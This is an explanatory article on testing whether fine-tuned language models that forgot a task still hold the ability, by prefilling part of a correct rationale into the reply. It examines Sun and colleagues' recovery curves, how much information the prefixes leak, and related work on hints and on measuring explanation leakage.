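# Testing what a language model still knows by giving it part of the reasoning

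## What does it mean to test a model's knowledge with part of the reasoning?

The partial-rationale test checks whether a language model that fails a task still has the ability to do it. An experimenter writes the beginning of a correct line of reasoning into the model's reply, lets the model continue, and sees whether it reaches the right answer. The main experiment of this kind tests models that once did a task well but stopped after training on something else. Understanding the test and the disagreement over what its results mean requires some background on how these models produce text and how they forget.

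### One token at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, the model picks one token on the basis of those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs again on the longer text. As *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on speeding up this loop, describes it, each new token becomes context for the next, until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a product:

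p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x_T the last, and the bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens. A model that starts badly therefore has some trouble recovering, because left-to-right generation makes earlier choices hard to revisit (*Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens. If an experimenter types the first ten words of the reply, the model computes the eleventh the same way it would if it had written those ten words itself. Researchers call this prefilling, and the whole test depends on it.

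A single prefilled token can change how long a model reasons and whether it answers correctly. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, took chains of reasoning that models had written for school mathematics problems, swapped the first word, and left the next 199 tokens unchanged. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets), replacing an opening such as "Okay" with "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. With factual questions, the effect on accuracy can be much larger. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models only the first token of the correct answer. On English questions whose answers were longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random token in the same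 place made every model worse, so the gain came from the particular token and not from prefilling itself.

### Instructions, rationales and forgetting

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In instruction fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, so the model learns to do what a user asks rather than simply continue the user's text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Forgetting in Language Models* that most practical applications use instruction-tuned models. These models expect a chat template, in which fixed markers separate the user's turn from the model's. The partial-rationale test puts the supplied reasoning directly after the marker that opens the model's turn, where the model's own words would normally start.

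Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) divides such a response into a reasoning chain and a final answer span. Every token depends on all the text before it, so the answer depends on the reasoning as well as the question. A rationale is a written chain of reasoning that leads from a question to its answer. The model under test, another model, or a person may write it.

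Developers may want to fine-tune a model on a second task, then a third, without starting over. Catastrophic forgetting is the fall in a network's performance on earlier tasks when it trains on new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989. Marek and colleagues demonstrated it in a small model of 2 million parameters, which they trained to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and then to add modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated before each new round of training.

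*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the usual explanation for forgetting, which is that training on new data overwrites weights that earlier tasks need. Sometimes this is unavoidable. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, close to the limit of what a network that small can store. It could then learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. A larger model, or one with less pretraining, had room for both. So real loss does happen, at least in small models near capacity, but this doesn't show that every collapse in accuracy is a loss of that kind.

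### A wrong answer with two possible causes

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained several models on fifteen classification tasks, one after another. One early task was sentence inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). The last task was topic classification, in which the model sorts questions from a Yahoo question-and-answer site by subject. After that last stage, a model answered "Health and Wellness" to a sentence-inference question that it had correctly answered "entailment" earlier in its training.

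"Health and Wellness" is not one of the possible answers, but it would be a sensible reply to the task the model had practised most recently. Perhaps the model can still compare two sentences, but the instruction now triggers topic classification instead. A model that had lost the ability to compare sentences and had only topic labels to fall back on might give the same answer.

Psychologists and linguists faced this ambiguity first. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on one occasion under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to machines and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model can fail because of the prompt format or a limit on the length of its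 reply, even if it has the capacity being tested. A single success does not prove that it has the capacity, either.

The title *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) refers to two possible reasons a model cannot answer a factual question. A model that cannot say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to recall it when asked in that direction. The same model may well answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig. An accuracy score counts the error the same way whether or not the model stored the fact.

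Sun and colleagues use the term pseudo-forgetting for cases where a model performs worse on something it could once do and the original instruction no longer brings out the ability, but the model still has it. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, similarly distinguish knowledge retention from what they call task alignment.

It matters whether a model lacks knowledge or cannot recall it, because the remedies differ. If a fact was never stored, Calderon and colleagues recommend changes to pretraining, such as a larger model or wider data. If the model has stored the fact but cannot recall it, they suggest later training that helps it use what it has stored. Similarly, if the sentence-inference model has lost its ability, developers have to teach it the task again, which may weaken other abilities if the model is already at capacity. If the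 ability survives, a better prompt or a little practice on old examples might be enough. A developer who guesses wrong either trains the model unnecessarily or keeps rewording prompts for an ability it no longer has.

### Facts and procedures

"Knowledge" in this literature covers both facts and skills. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) follows cognitive science in separating factual knowledge, which can be stated, from procedural knowledge, which shows in skilled performance. "Paris is the capital of France" is factual knowledge. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is procedural, because the model may never have seen that pair of sentences and has to compare them instead of looking up a stored answer.

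Hints work differently for facts and procedures. The answer to a factual question is usually a name or a date, and the natural hint is a piece of that answer, as in the experiment of Sok and colleagues, so the hint reveals part of the answer. A procedure has steps, so an experimenter can supply some of them and leave the model to work out the rest, along with the answer. The partial-rationale test is therefore better suited to procedures than to bare facts, but the steps supplied may be the ones the model could not have carried out.

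### The test, step by step

The experimenter starts with a question that the model now gets wrong and a correct rationale for it, then chooses the prefix fraction, k, which is the share of the rationale's words to supply, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Sun and colleagues split the rationale at the spaces, multiply the number of words by k and round down, so a rationale of 100 words gives a prefix of 20 words at k = 0.2. The cut often falls in the middle of a sentence. The model receives the original question, followed by the prefix as the start of its own response, and continues from there. Only the final answer counts towards the score.

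One of their rationales for a sentence-inference question begins with the statement that one must analyse the two sentences to establish the logical relationship between them. It then starts to restate the first sentence, which is about a smart doctor who passed on a tip through the coroner, and the prefix at k = 0.2 ends there. If the model that answered "Health and Wellness" is given a similar opening for its own question, then compares the two sentences and ends with "entailment", it has recovered on that question.

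One question says little, so the experimenter repeats this over a whole test set and at several values of k:

A(k) = (questions answered correctly with a fraction k of the rationale supplied) ÷ (all questions)

Plotting A(k) against k gives the recovery curve. At k = 0, it shows the model's ordinary accuracy after forgetting. At k = 1, the model has the complete rationale and little to do but state the conclusion, so a high score is weak evidence that it still knows the task. Accuracy at low k is more informative because most of the reasoning is still missing. The baseline for comparison is the model's accuracy before it forgot the task, and Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose back towards that level as k increased.

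### Two readings of a recovery

On one reading, the model had the ability all along, but the instruction no longer triggered it. Given the opening words of the rationale, the model could produce the rest. Similarly, people with a word on the tip of their tongue cannot produce it, yet hearing its first sound often helps them recall it. One established theory attributes the difficulty to a weak link between the word's meaning and its sound, with the word itself still in memory. Sok and colleagues based the idea for their experiment on such cases, but they offer the comparison as an analogy and do not claim that people and language models share a mechanism.

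On the other reading, the model answered correctly because the prefix gave it information it lacked. In an example from Sok and colleagues, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess "Paris" without knowing the fact. Leakage is information in the supplied text that lets a model reach the answer without the ability under test, and a rationale can leak without stating its conclusion. An opening about the logical relationship between two sentences doesn't hint that the answer is "entailment", but it does show that the task is not topic classification. A model that cannot compare sentences could use that cue to stop giving topic labels and guess among "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". If the three answers were equally common, its accuracy would rise from zero to about a third. A longer prefix helps more directly. Once it states that everything in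 the second sentence is already in the first, the model only has to supply the label.

Sun and colleagues give two possible explanations for a recovery. The model may have forgotten the task completely and be using the pieces of the solution it is given, or it may have kept the ability and be producing the critical steps on its own. A model may also keep a weakened version of the ability and rely on the prefix for the rest, and the proportions may shift as k grows. When a model recovers the right answer, we therefore still have to work out how much of it came from the model and how much from the prefix.

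## How is the partial-rationale test run, and what did it find?

Sun and colleagues published the main experiment in July 2025, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained language models on fifteen tasks in sequence, chose tasks on which accuracy had fallen a lot, and gave each final model the opening of a correct rationale. Accuracy returned to its earlier level, but only when the models received between 30% and 80% of the rationale.

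### Fifteen tasks in sequence

In every task, the model reads a short text and chooses from a fixed list of answers. Four tasks concern sentiment, such as whether a film review is favourable, three concern topic, and three concern sentence inference. In the other five, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, compares the meaning of one word in two sentences, or answers questions about a passage or an everyday situation. Sun and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples per task and kept 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

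They give recovery points for two of the tasks, both of which test sentence inference. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) draws on many kinds of writing and allows three answers: "yes", "it is not possible to tell" and "no". RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) uses news and Wikipedia text and allows two answers, because the model only has to decide whether the second text follows from the first. Random guessing would therefore score about a third on MNLI and about half on RTE.

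The researchers ran the sequence in two orders. One starts with MNLI and ends with the Yahoo topic questions, and the other starts with Yelp reviews and ends with the word-sense task. RTE comes seventh in both, so eight more tasks follow it. Both orders include two more sentence-inference tasks after MNLI, one of which is RTE, so the models kept training on this general skill for a while after finishing MNLI.

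The five models are Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral, and Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-7B from Alibaba. The number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions. The researchers trained all the weights of the smallest model. For the others, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. After training, the original weights of the larger models therefore still held whatever those models had learned about comparing sentences in pretraining, although the added weights could interfere with it.

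All the models forgot earlier tasks when trained on one task after another without practice on old examples. Averaged over the two task orders, Mistral-7B scored 78.7% on tasks it had just learned and 69.1% on the same fifteen tasks at the end. Llama2-13B fell from 82.2% to 70.3%. The forgetting rate, which measures the average drop on earlier tasks, was 23.1 points for Qwen2-0.5B, 13.0 for Llama2-13B and 10.7 for Mistral-7B. Sun and colleagues conclude that larger models resist forgetting better, but size can't be the only factor, since Mistral-7B forgot less than Llama2-13B, which is almost twice as large.

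Llama2-13B's accuracy fell because it was trained on the tasks one after another. When it was trained on all fifteen together, it averaged 83.5%, so a model of this size can hold all the skills at once.

The model's wrong answers suggest which kind of error a prefix is better suited to fix. One MNLI question describes a northerner who takes his cloak and hat from a small boy, and asks whether he left them behind. After training on MNLI, the model correctly answered "no". After the next task, also sentence inference, it still reasoned that the passage contradicted the claim that he left them behind, but it answered "yes". After the whole sequence of tasks, it assigned the question to the topic of probability theory and answered "0". Sun and colleagues call the "0" error instruction drift and the "yes" error knowledge drift. A prefix seems better suited to instruction drift, because the opening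 of a rationale shows what kind of task the question belongs to. In the "yes" case, the model had already compared the two texts correctly and went wrong only when it chose the label.

### Writing the rationale and cutting it

Sun and colleagues generated their reference rationales with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. They gave it each question and its correct answer, and asked it to explain why the answer was right. They also prefilled its reply with a statement of the answer, so that the rationale after it would mention the answer only at the end or not at all. The reference rationales therefore come from a model that was given the answer, and may differ from the reasoning of a model that has to find it.

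Each example in the data consisted of an instruction, a rationale and an answer. The trained models reply similarly, with a rationale and then a label after a result marker. A prefix from the reference rationale should therefore resemble what a model learned to write when it was trained on the task. This helps if the aim is to trigger an old skill, but the result might not carry over to rationales in another style.

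The number of words supplied is k times the length of the rationale, rounded down. Here is a made-up 36-word rationale for the question about the northerner: "We need to compare what happens to the cloak and hat in each sentence. In the first, the northerner takes them from a boy. In the second, he leaves them behind. The two sentences therefore conflict."

| k | 36 × k | Words supplied | Last words of the prefix |
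|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 | "We need to" |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 7 | "compare what happens to" |
| 0.4 | 14.4 | 14 | "and hat in each sentence." |
| 0.6 | 21.6 | 21 | "the northerner takes them" |
| 0.8 | 28.8 | 28 | "In the second, he" |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | "sentences therefore conflict." |

At k = 0.2, the prefix indicates only that something has to be compared. At 0.4, it includes what to compare, but the model still has to work out what each sentence contains and judge whether the two are compatible. At 0.8, half of the comparison is done. The prefix is a fraction of the rationale's words, not of its reasoning steps, so going from 0.2 to 0.4 may help the model much more with one rationale than with another. Averaging over a test set smooths out these differences, and the recovery curve cannot show which words helped.

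### The recovery curve

Accuracy on the forgotten tasks rose as k increased, for models of every size. Llama2-13B returned to its earlier level at k = 0.3 on RTE and at k = 0.4 on MNLI. Sun and colleagues also give the value of k at which each model steadily regained its earlier level on both tasks:

| Model | Weights trained | k for steady recovery on MNLI and RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | all | 0.8 |
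| Mistral-7B | added ones only (LoRA) | 0.6 |
| Llama2-7B | added ones only (LoRA) | 0.5 |
| Llama2-13B | added ones only (LoRA) | 0.4 |

The list leaves out Qwen2-7B. At k = 0.2, the 7B and 13B models had recovered part of their lost accuracy.

Sun and colleagues relate the amount of help a model needs to the difficulty of the task and the size of the model. Both relationships are plausible, but the data are thin. The smallest model needed the longest prefix, but it was also the only one in which training had changed every weight, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of the training method. The two Llama2 models share a family and a training method, and they differ by only one step of 0.1. With 500 test questions and accuracy around 80%, chance alone can move a score by three or four points either way, which may be enough to shift a recovery point by one step. The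 earlier recovery on RTE may also be partly due to the task having only two possible answers, since a model that has only worked out which kind of task it faces can already guess half of them correctly.

The baseline was also measured when the model wrote the whole rationale itself, before it forgot the task. At k = 0.8, Qwen2-0.5B writes only the last fifth, after a larger model has written the rest. Matching the baseline accuracy therefore requires much less of the small model, and doesn't show that it has fully regained its old ability. The comparison is fairer for Llama2-13B at k = 0.3, because the model still has to write more than two thirds of the reasoning.

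### Two explanations the curve cannot separate

Sun and colleagues offer two explanations, complete forgetting and surviving ability, which rest on different parts of the curve. The evidence for complete forgetting is that even their largest model needed 40% of the rationale to recover on MNLI. The evidence for surviving ability is that accuracy had already improved in the range up to k = 0.2, where their check found that the prefix seldom determines the answer. But no model in their list regained its earlier accuracy in that range. Full recovery came only at values of k where, by their own account, the prefix starts to carry relevant information. If the models had fully recovered at k = 0.1 or 0.2, complete forgetting would be much harder to defend.

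Partial recovery at low k is also ambiguous, because a model can gain accuracy by guessing among the valid labels once the prefix reveals the kind of task. To rule this out, one would need to know how much the prefix improves the accuracy of a model that never learned the task.

The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that this experiment "cannot directly prove the existence of pseudo forgetting", because the prefix may introduce critical information. It motivated their second experiment, in which they add meaningless text to the instruction and supply no reasoning. They are less careful in the abstract, where they list recovery with a partial rationale as the first of two demonstrations that the abilities survive. The appendix is right, because the curve shows only that forgotten models can use the start of a correct rationale, which they might also be able to do if the skill had been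 erased.

### A prefix in the reply or a hint in the prompt

In the partial-rationale test, the experimenter puts part of a solution in the model's reply, so the model's first new token continues an unfinished sentence. The experimenter could instead put the partial solution in the prompt, next to the question, as a hint. The model would then read it but start its own reply from scratch.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use the prompt version to predict how well large models will do from tests on small ones. One of their methods, truncation, makes almost the same cut as the partial-rationale test: it takes the first part of a reference solution and stops at a word boundary. They reworded the solutions to leave out the final answer and placed the cut text in the model's context before it replied. On mathematics problems and hard exam questions, accuracy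 under truncation moved little until the models had seen most of the solution. The weaker models in one series, on school mathematics, scored at most 12% even with the whole of it.

This looks quite different from the partial recovery at k = 0.2 in the forgetting experiment, but placement alone may not explain the difference. Mathematics problems have far more possible answers than classification tasks, so a model gains far less on mathematics from learning what kind of answer to give. The models of van Adrichem and colleagues also had not lost the ability through later training.

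For a model that has forgotten a task, it probably matters whether the partial rationale goes in the prompt or in the reply. A hint in the prompt gives the model information, but the model still has to start the reply itself, and it may start with "This question belongs to the topic of" as it learned to do most recently. A prefix in the reply gives the same information and also starts the reply. The prefix should therefore help much more than the same words in the prompt if pseudo-forgetting is mainly a matter of starting the reply wrongly, and about equally if the model lacks the ability and is relying on the information supplied. Neither Sun and colleagues nor van Adrichem and colleagues compared the two placements on a forgotten model. A hint can also change what the model writes about. When van Adrichem and colleagues put complete solutions in the context of models that served as teachers,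 some of those models referred to the "hint" in their replies.

A prefix in the reply can be closed, so that the model must answer at once, or left open, so that it can go on reasoning, as in the partial-rationale test. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Reasoning that Travels*. They split a stronger model's reasoning into ten segments and gave weaker models the first one, the first two, and so on. With incomplete prefixes, the weaker models often did better when they could continue. When they had to answer at once, their accuracy on competition mathematics and logic puzzles stayed low until the prefix extended late into the reasoning. The gap between the two conditions roughly indicates how much the weaker model contributes. The forgetting experiment has no equivalent of the closed condition.

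The reply version works only if the experimenter can write into the model's turn. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but with a commercial model it depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explained to users of its Claude models how to do this and recommended it to improve performance. By April 2026, Claude 4.6 and later models did not accept a prefilled reply, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of software for AI agents. Outside researchers who want to test these models would have to put hints in the prompt instead.

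### Scope and later uses

The experiment covers small open models released in 2023 and 2024, and the recovery points come from two tasks that test much the same skill. All the reference rationales come from one model and one prompt. Sun and colleagues describe the benchmark tasks as relatively simple, which makes them less likely to cause forgetting, and suggest repeating the work on a harder set. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a forgotten skill in programming or long mathematical reasoning would respond. In those areas, the first fifth of a rationale may contain the one idea that solves the problem.

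No replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. Research on recoverable forgetting has continued with other methods. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), for example, tracks a model's recall of 422 facts during fine-tuning and checks how it ranks the possible answers. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes nearly the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning can stop a model from writing out complete reasoning even though its answers stay accurate.

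Prefixes of correct solutions are now commonly used for other purposes. Four works from 2025 and 2026, cited by van Adrichem and colleagues, supply them during reinforcement learning so that a model can learn from problems it never solves unaided. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues is more relevant to the recovery curve. Their weaker models had forgotten nothing, and accuracy still generally rose with the length of the prefix. With the complete reasoning, these models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models on competition mathematics, on average, though one of them solved only 16% of those problems alone. A rising curve is therefore expected with or without forgetting, so most of the evidence has to come from the curve's low end.

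Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separate starting a solution from carrying it out, which is close to what the partial-rationale test tries to do. Their task is a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers, and it came to use fewer and fewer of the possible solutions. When they supplied only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", for routes the model now rarely took, the share of attempts that reached a valid solution by the chosen route rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

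Some of that rise is automatic, since the prefix makes the choice that the model had stopped making. A comparison with an earlier stage of training is more convincing, because the same openings then led to a valid solution only 11.3% of the time. The model had become better at finishing these routes while choosing them less often, so a drop in how often a model does something can hide a growing ability to do it. The prefix here is also very short and leaves all the later arithmetic to the model, which makes the result easier to interpret than recovery at k = 0.4.

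Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, supplies no reasoning at all. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a much newer model, on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then briefly on unrelated everyday instructions. Afterwards, none of the copies he checked reasoned before answering unless he started the reply with the marker that opens the reasoning section. With the marker, one copy that had seen 4,480 solutions once each solved 94.7% of the test problems, compared with 94.6% before the unrelated training. The marker contains nothing about any particular problem, so information in the prefix cannot explain this score.

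Another copy had seen 579 solutions about eight times each. It solved only 59.3% with the marker, down from 95.4%, and prompting it to keep going when it stopped early recovered less than half of the difference between the two copies. Sheikh then found that five small updates of reasoning training closed almost the entire gap. So a model can still have most of an ability even when it fails to recover with a prefix, which would look like real loss under the logic of the partial-rationale test.

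## How much of the recovery comes from information in the prefix?

A correct prefix can raise a model's accuracy by giving the answer, giving evidence for it, showing what the task is, or showing which labels are allowed. The made-up rationale about the northerner's cloak and hat does the first three. Its last sentence, "The two sentences therefore conflict", amounts to the answer. The earlier sentences, in which he takes the clothes and then leaves them behind, are evidence. The opening, about comparing what happens in each sentence, shows only that the task is comparison rather than topic classification. If the rationale also used the word "contradiction", even to reject it, it would point to the allowed labels.

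Some of this information raises accuracy much more than the rest. A model without the ability can guess about a third of the MNLI answers correctly if it knows the task and the three labels. If the prefix also rules out one wrong label each time, guessing gets half of them right. If the prefix contains the answer, the model only has to copy it.

### How often the prefix gives the answer away

Sun and colleagues checked how often their prefixes contained the answer. They sampled 100 reference rationales from MNLI and 100 from RTE, cut each at six values of k, and asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, whether one could conclude the correct answer directly from the partial rationale, with no further reasoning. These are the shares of prefixes that, according to GPT-4o, did not give the answer away:

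| k | MNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 97% | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 97% | 95.5% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 87% | 85.5% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 78% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 53.0% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 36% | 30.0% |

Up to k = 0.2, about one prefix in twenty reveals the answer, which Sun and colleagues consider acceptable. They also state that prefixes this short "introduce no task-relevant information". Their check does not support that claim, because GPT-4o judged only whether the prefix determined the answer. In their example about the smart doctor, the 20% prefix explicitly states that the aim is to establish the logical relationship between two sentences. A model that had been answering with topics could learn a good deal from that.

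The judging prompt was also lenient because GPT-4o saw the partial rationale and the correct answer but not the two sentences in question, which the model under test does see. The prompt also told GPT-4o to ignore anything about those sentences that the rationale did not mention. Suppose a prefix says that the northerner took the cloak and hat and therefore had them with him afterwards. A judge who doesn't know what the second sentence claims can't work out the answer from this, but a model that can read the claim that he left them behind has been given the harder half of the comparison.

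The figures are also imprecise. Six leaks in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 12%, and at k = 0.5 the margin of error is around ten points either way. Sun and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones.

### Evidence that falls short of the answer

A prefix can help a great deal before it contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues gave weaker models the reasoning of stronger ones in ten cumulative segments and recorded the segment in which the correct answer first appeared. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the segment where the answer appeared, but when they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before it.

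Cheng and colleagues then looked at 494 prefixes that did not contain the answer but led a model to solve a problem it could not solve alone. A language model sorted them by the kind of help they gave, and its labels matched the researchers' judgment in 42 of the 50 cases they inspected. In 47.6% of the prefixes, the help was an approach, such as a useful equation or a way of dividing the problem into cases, which left the derivation to the model. In 47.4%, it was intermediate results, which completed part of the derivation. The rest were mixed or unclear. Both kinds of help would usually count as giving nothing away under the standard that GPT-4o applied to the MNLI and RTE prefixes.

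Early success is harder to interpret when there are few possible answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the reasoning stated the answer, even though the models had to answer at once. Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to the weaker models' existing knowledge and their habits in choosing options. MNLI and RTE have even fewer options than MMLU-Pro.

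Reasoning can also push a model towards an answer that the reasoning never states. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, used a separate model to delete statements of the answer from chains of reasoning, then gave the edited chains to other models. The task was to compute clinical values from patient notes. Pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time without any reasoning and up to 66% of the time with shared reasoning. Some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. A short prefix would probably have a weaker effect, because these chains were complete apart from the deleted statements, and the last step of a calculation nearly fixes its result. But the edited chains clearly still contained evidence for the answer, as do the reworded solutions that van Adrichem and colleagues used as hints.

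### The prompt that produced the rationales

Sun and colleagues wanted the reference rationales to give the answer only at the end or not at all, so they prefilled Llama's reply with a statement of the answer. But their template puts that statement inside the rationale field, after a separate answer field.

The stored rationales almost certainly don't include the statement of the answer. If they did, a 10% prefix would often contain the label, but GPT-4o judged that 96% of the MNLI prefixes at k = 0.1 did not give the answer away. The published example also begins with the reasoning itself. The researchers seem to have kept only what Llama wrote after the template.

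A writer that has just stated the answer has less reason to repeat it, but the prompt doesn't guarantee that it won't. The written guidelines ask for a detailed, clear and unambiguous rationale and don't mention withholding the answer. The evidence for a low leak rate at k = 0.1 and 0.2 therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o's check rather than from the template.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how showing a model the answer changes its chain of reasoning. They had one model solve 935 mathematics problems, once from the problem alone and once with a prompt that gave the correct answer and asked the model to reach it. They kept only solutions that ended with the correct answer. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 26.6% of the chains written without it and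 47.4% of those written with it. When the prompt showed the answer but asked the model to derive it first, the figure was 36.0%.

These rates do not apply to sentence inference, where GPT-4o found far fewer early leaks. The tendency to argue towards a known conclusion may well apply there, and it can affect a rationale even when the label does not appear early. A writer that knows the answer is "contradiction" can describe the first sentence in terms that already clash with the second. Rationales for "neutral" might often open with different phrases from rationales for "entailment". A judge who asks whether the prefix settles the answer would miss such cues, but a model trained on thousands of similar rationales might pick them up.

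Using a writer that hasn't seen the answer would avoid most of this. Llama could write several rationales this way, and the researchers could keep one that reached the correct answer. Alternatively, they could use the rationale that the tested model wrote before it forgot the task. Sun and colleagues had such rationales and used the first fifth of each in a later experiment. Their example says that a doctor gave a tip, which implies "the presence and involvement of a doctor". They describe it as containing no key information, but if the second sentence is about whether a doctor was involved, that clause provides much of the answer.

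### What a model without the ability would score

The leak rates make it possible to estimate how well a model could do with no ability at all. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Sun and colleagues. Suppose the model copies the answer whenever the prefix gives it away and otherwise guesses evenly among the permitted labels. If L(k) is the share of prefixes that give the answer away, its accuracy on MNLI is:

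A(k) = L(k) + (1 − L(k)) ÷ 3

At k = 0.4, for example, L is 27%, so the model copies 27% of the answers and correctly guesses a third of the remaining 73%, for a total of about 51%. For RTE, the divisor is 2 because it has two labels.

| k | MNLI, no ability | RTE, no ability | Models that steadily recover at this k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 52% | none |
| 0.2 | 37% | 52% | none |
| 0.3 | 44% | 57% | none |
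| 0.4 | 51% | 61% | Llama2-13B |
| 0.5 | 67% | 72% | Llama2-7B |
| 0.6 | 84% | 82% | Mistral-7B |

Suppose each model scored 80% on both tasks before it forgot them, which is close to what the larger models averaged on tasks they had just learned. Copying and guessing alone would then score slightly higher than Mistral-7B did at k = 0.6, so its recovery is not evidence that the ability survived. Qwen2-0.5B's recovery is no better as evidence, because it needed k = 0.8, which is beyond the range of the leakage check and where the leak rate is presumably even higher.

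Llama2-13B's recovery is the hardest to explain by information in the prefix. To reach 80% on MNLI at k = 0.4, the model must correctly answer about 73% of the questions whose prefixes do not reveal the answer, and guessing would yield only 33%. Weaker evidence in those prefixes does not easily explain the difference, because even if every one of them ruled out a wrong label, a guessing model would reach only 64% overall. Prefix information also does not account for the same model's recovery on RTE at k = 0.3, since copying the answer when the prefix reveals it and guessing otherwise would give 57%.

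Llama2-7B falls in between. At k = 0.5 on MNLI, it needs to be right on about 59% of the questions without a leak. If each of those prefixes ruled out one wrong label, a model with no ability would score about 76% overall. Uncertainty in the leak rate could account for the gap between that score and the assumed baseline, so this recovery is weak evidence at best.

Sun and colleagues treat the partial recovery at k = 0.2 as a possible sign of surviving ability. The calculation implies that accuracy at that point must be well above 37% on MNLI, or 52% on RTE, to be strong evidence of that ability. An improvement from 10% to 35% on MNLI would look impressive on the curve but would require no ability to compare sentences.

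These figures come from a crude calculation. Real models copy imperfectly, so a model without the ability would score lower than calculated, but they can also use hints that fall short of the answer, which would raise its score. The calculation also can't show whether Llama2-13B kept what it learned from MNLI or used a general skill from pretraining. Testing a control model never trained on MNLI could distinguish the two.

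### How research on explanations handles leakage

Researchers who evaluate written explanations ran into this problem several years earlier. One measure of an explanation is simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's output after reading it. An explanation that only restates the output gets a perfect score even though it doesn't explain anything.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with this by splitting the explanations into two groups. An explanation leaks if the observer, which is usually another language model, can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. Within each group, they measure how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy over the question alone, then average the two groups with equal weight:

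LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The observer's accuracy rises by 40 points (from 60% to 100%) on those 90 and by 10 points (from 50% to 60%) on the other ten. The plain average gain is 37 points, but LAS is 25 because it weights the two groups equally.

Their definition of a leak is much broader than the one GPT-4o applied, since it counts any pattern that lets a trained observer guess correctly. In e-SNLI, a collection of sentence-inference questions with explanations written by people, about 97% of the explanations leaked the label by this definition. Those explanations were complete, so we can infer little from this figure about the first fifth of one. But the method would suit prefixes well, because a small classifier trained to predict the label from the prefix alone would test whether openings written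 by a model that knew the answer differ from label to label. If the classifier did no better than chance on new prefixes at k = 0.2, the claim that short prefixes carry little evidence would be much stronger.

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a different baseline. It combines the question and its answer into a sentence that gives no reason, such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach". The score is how much adding the real rationale to this sentence increases the log probability that an evaluation model assigns to the label. This works badly if the baseline sentence already makes the label obvious, because the rationale then has almost nothing to add.

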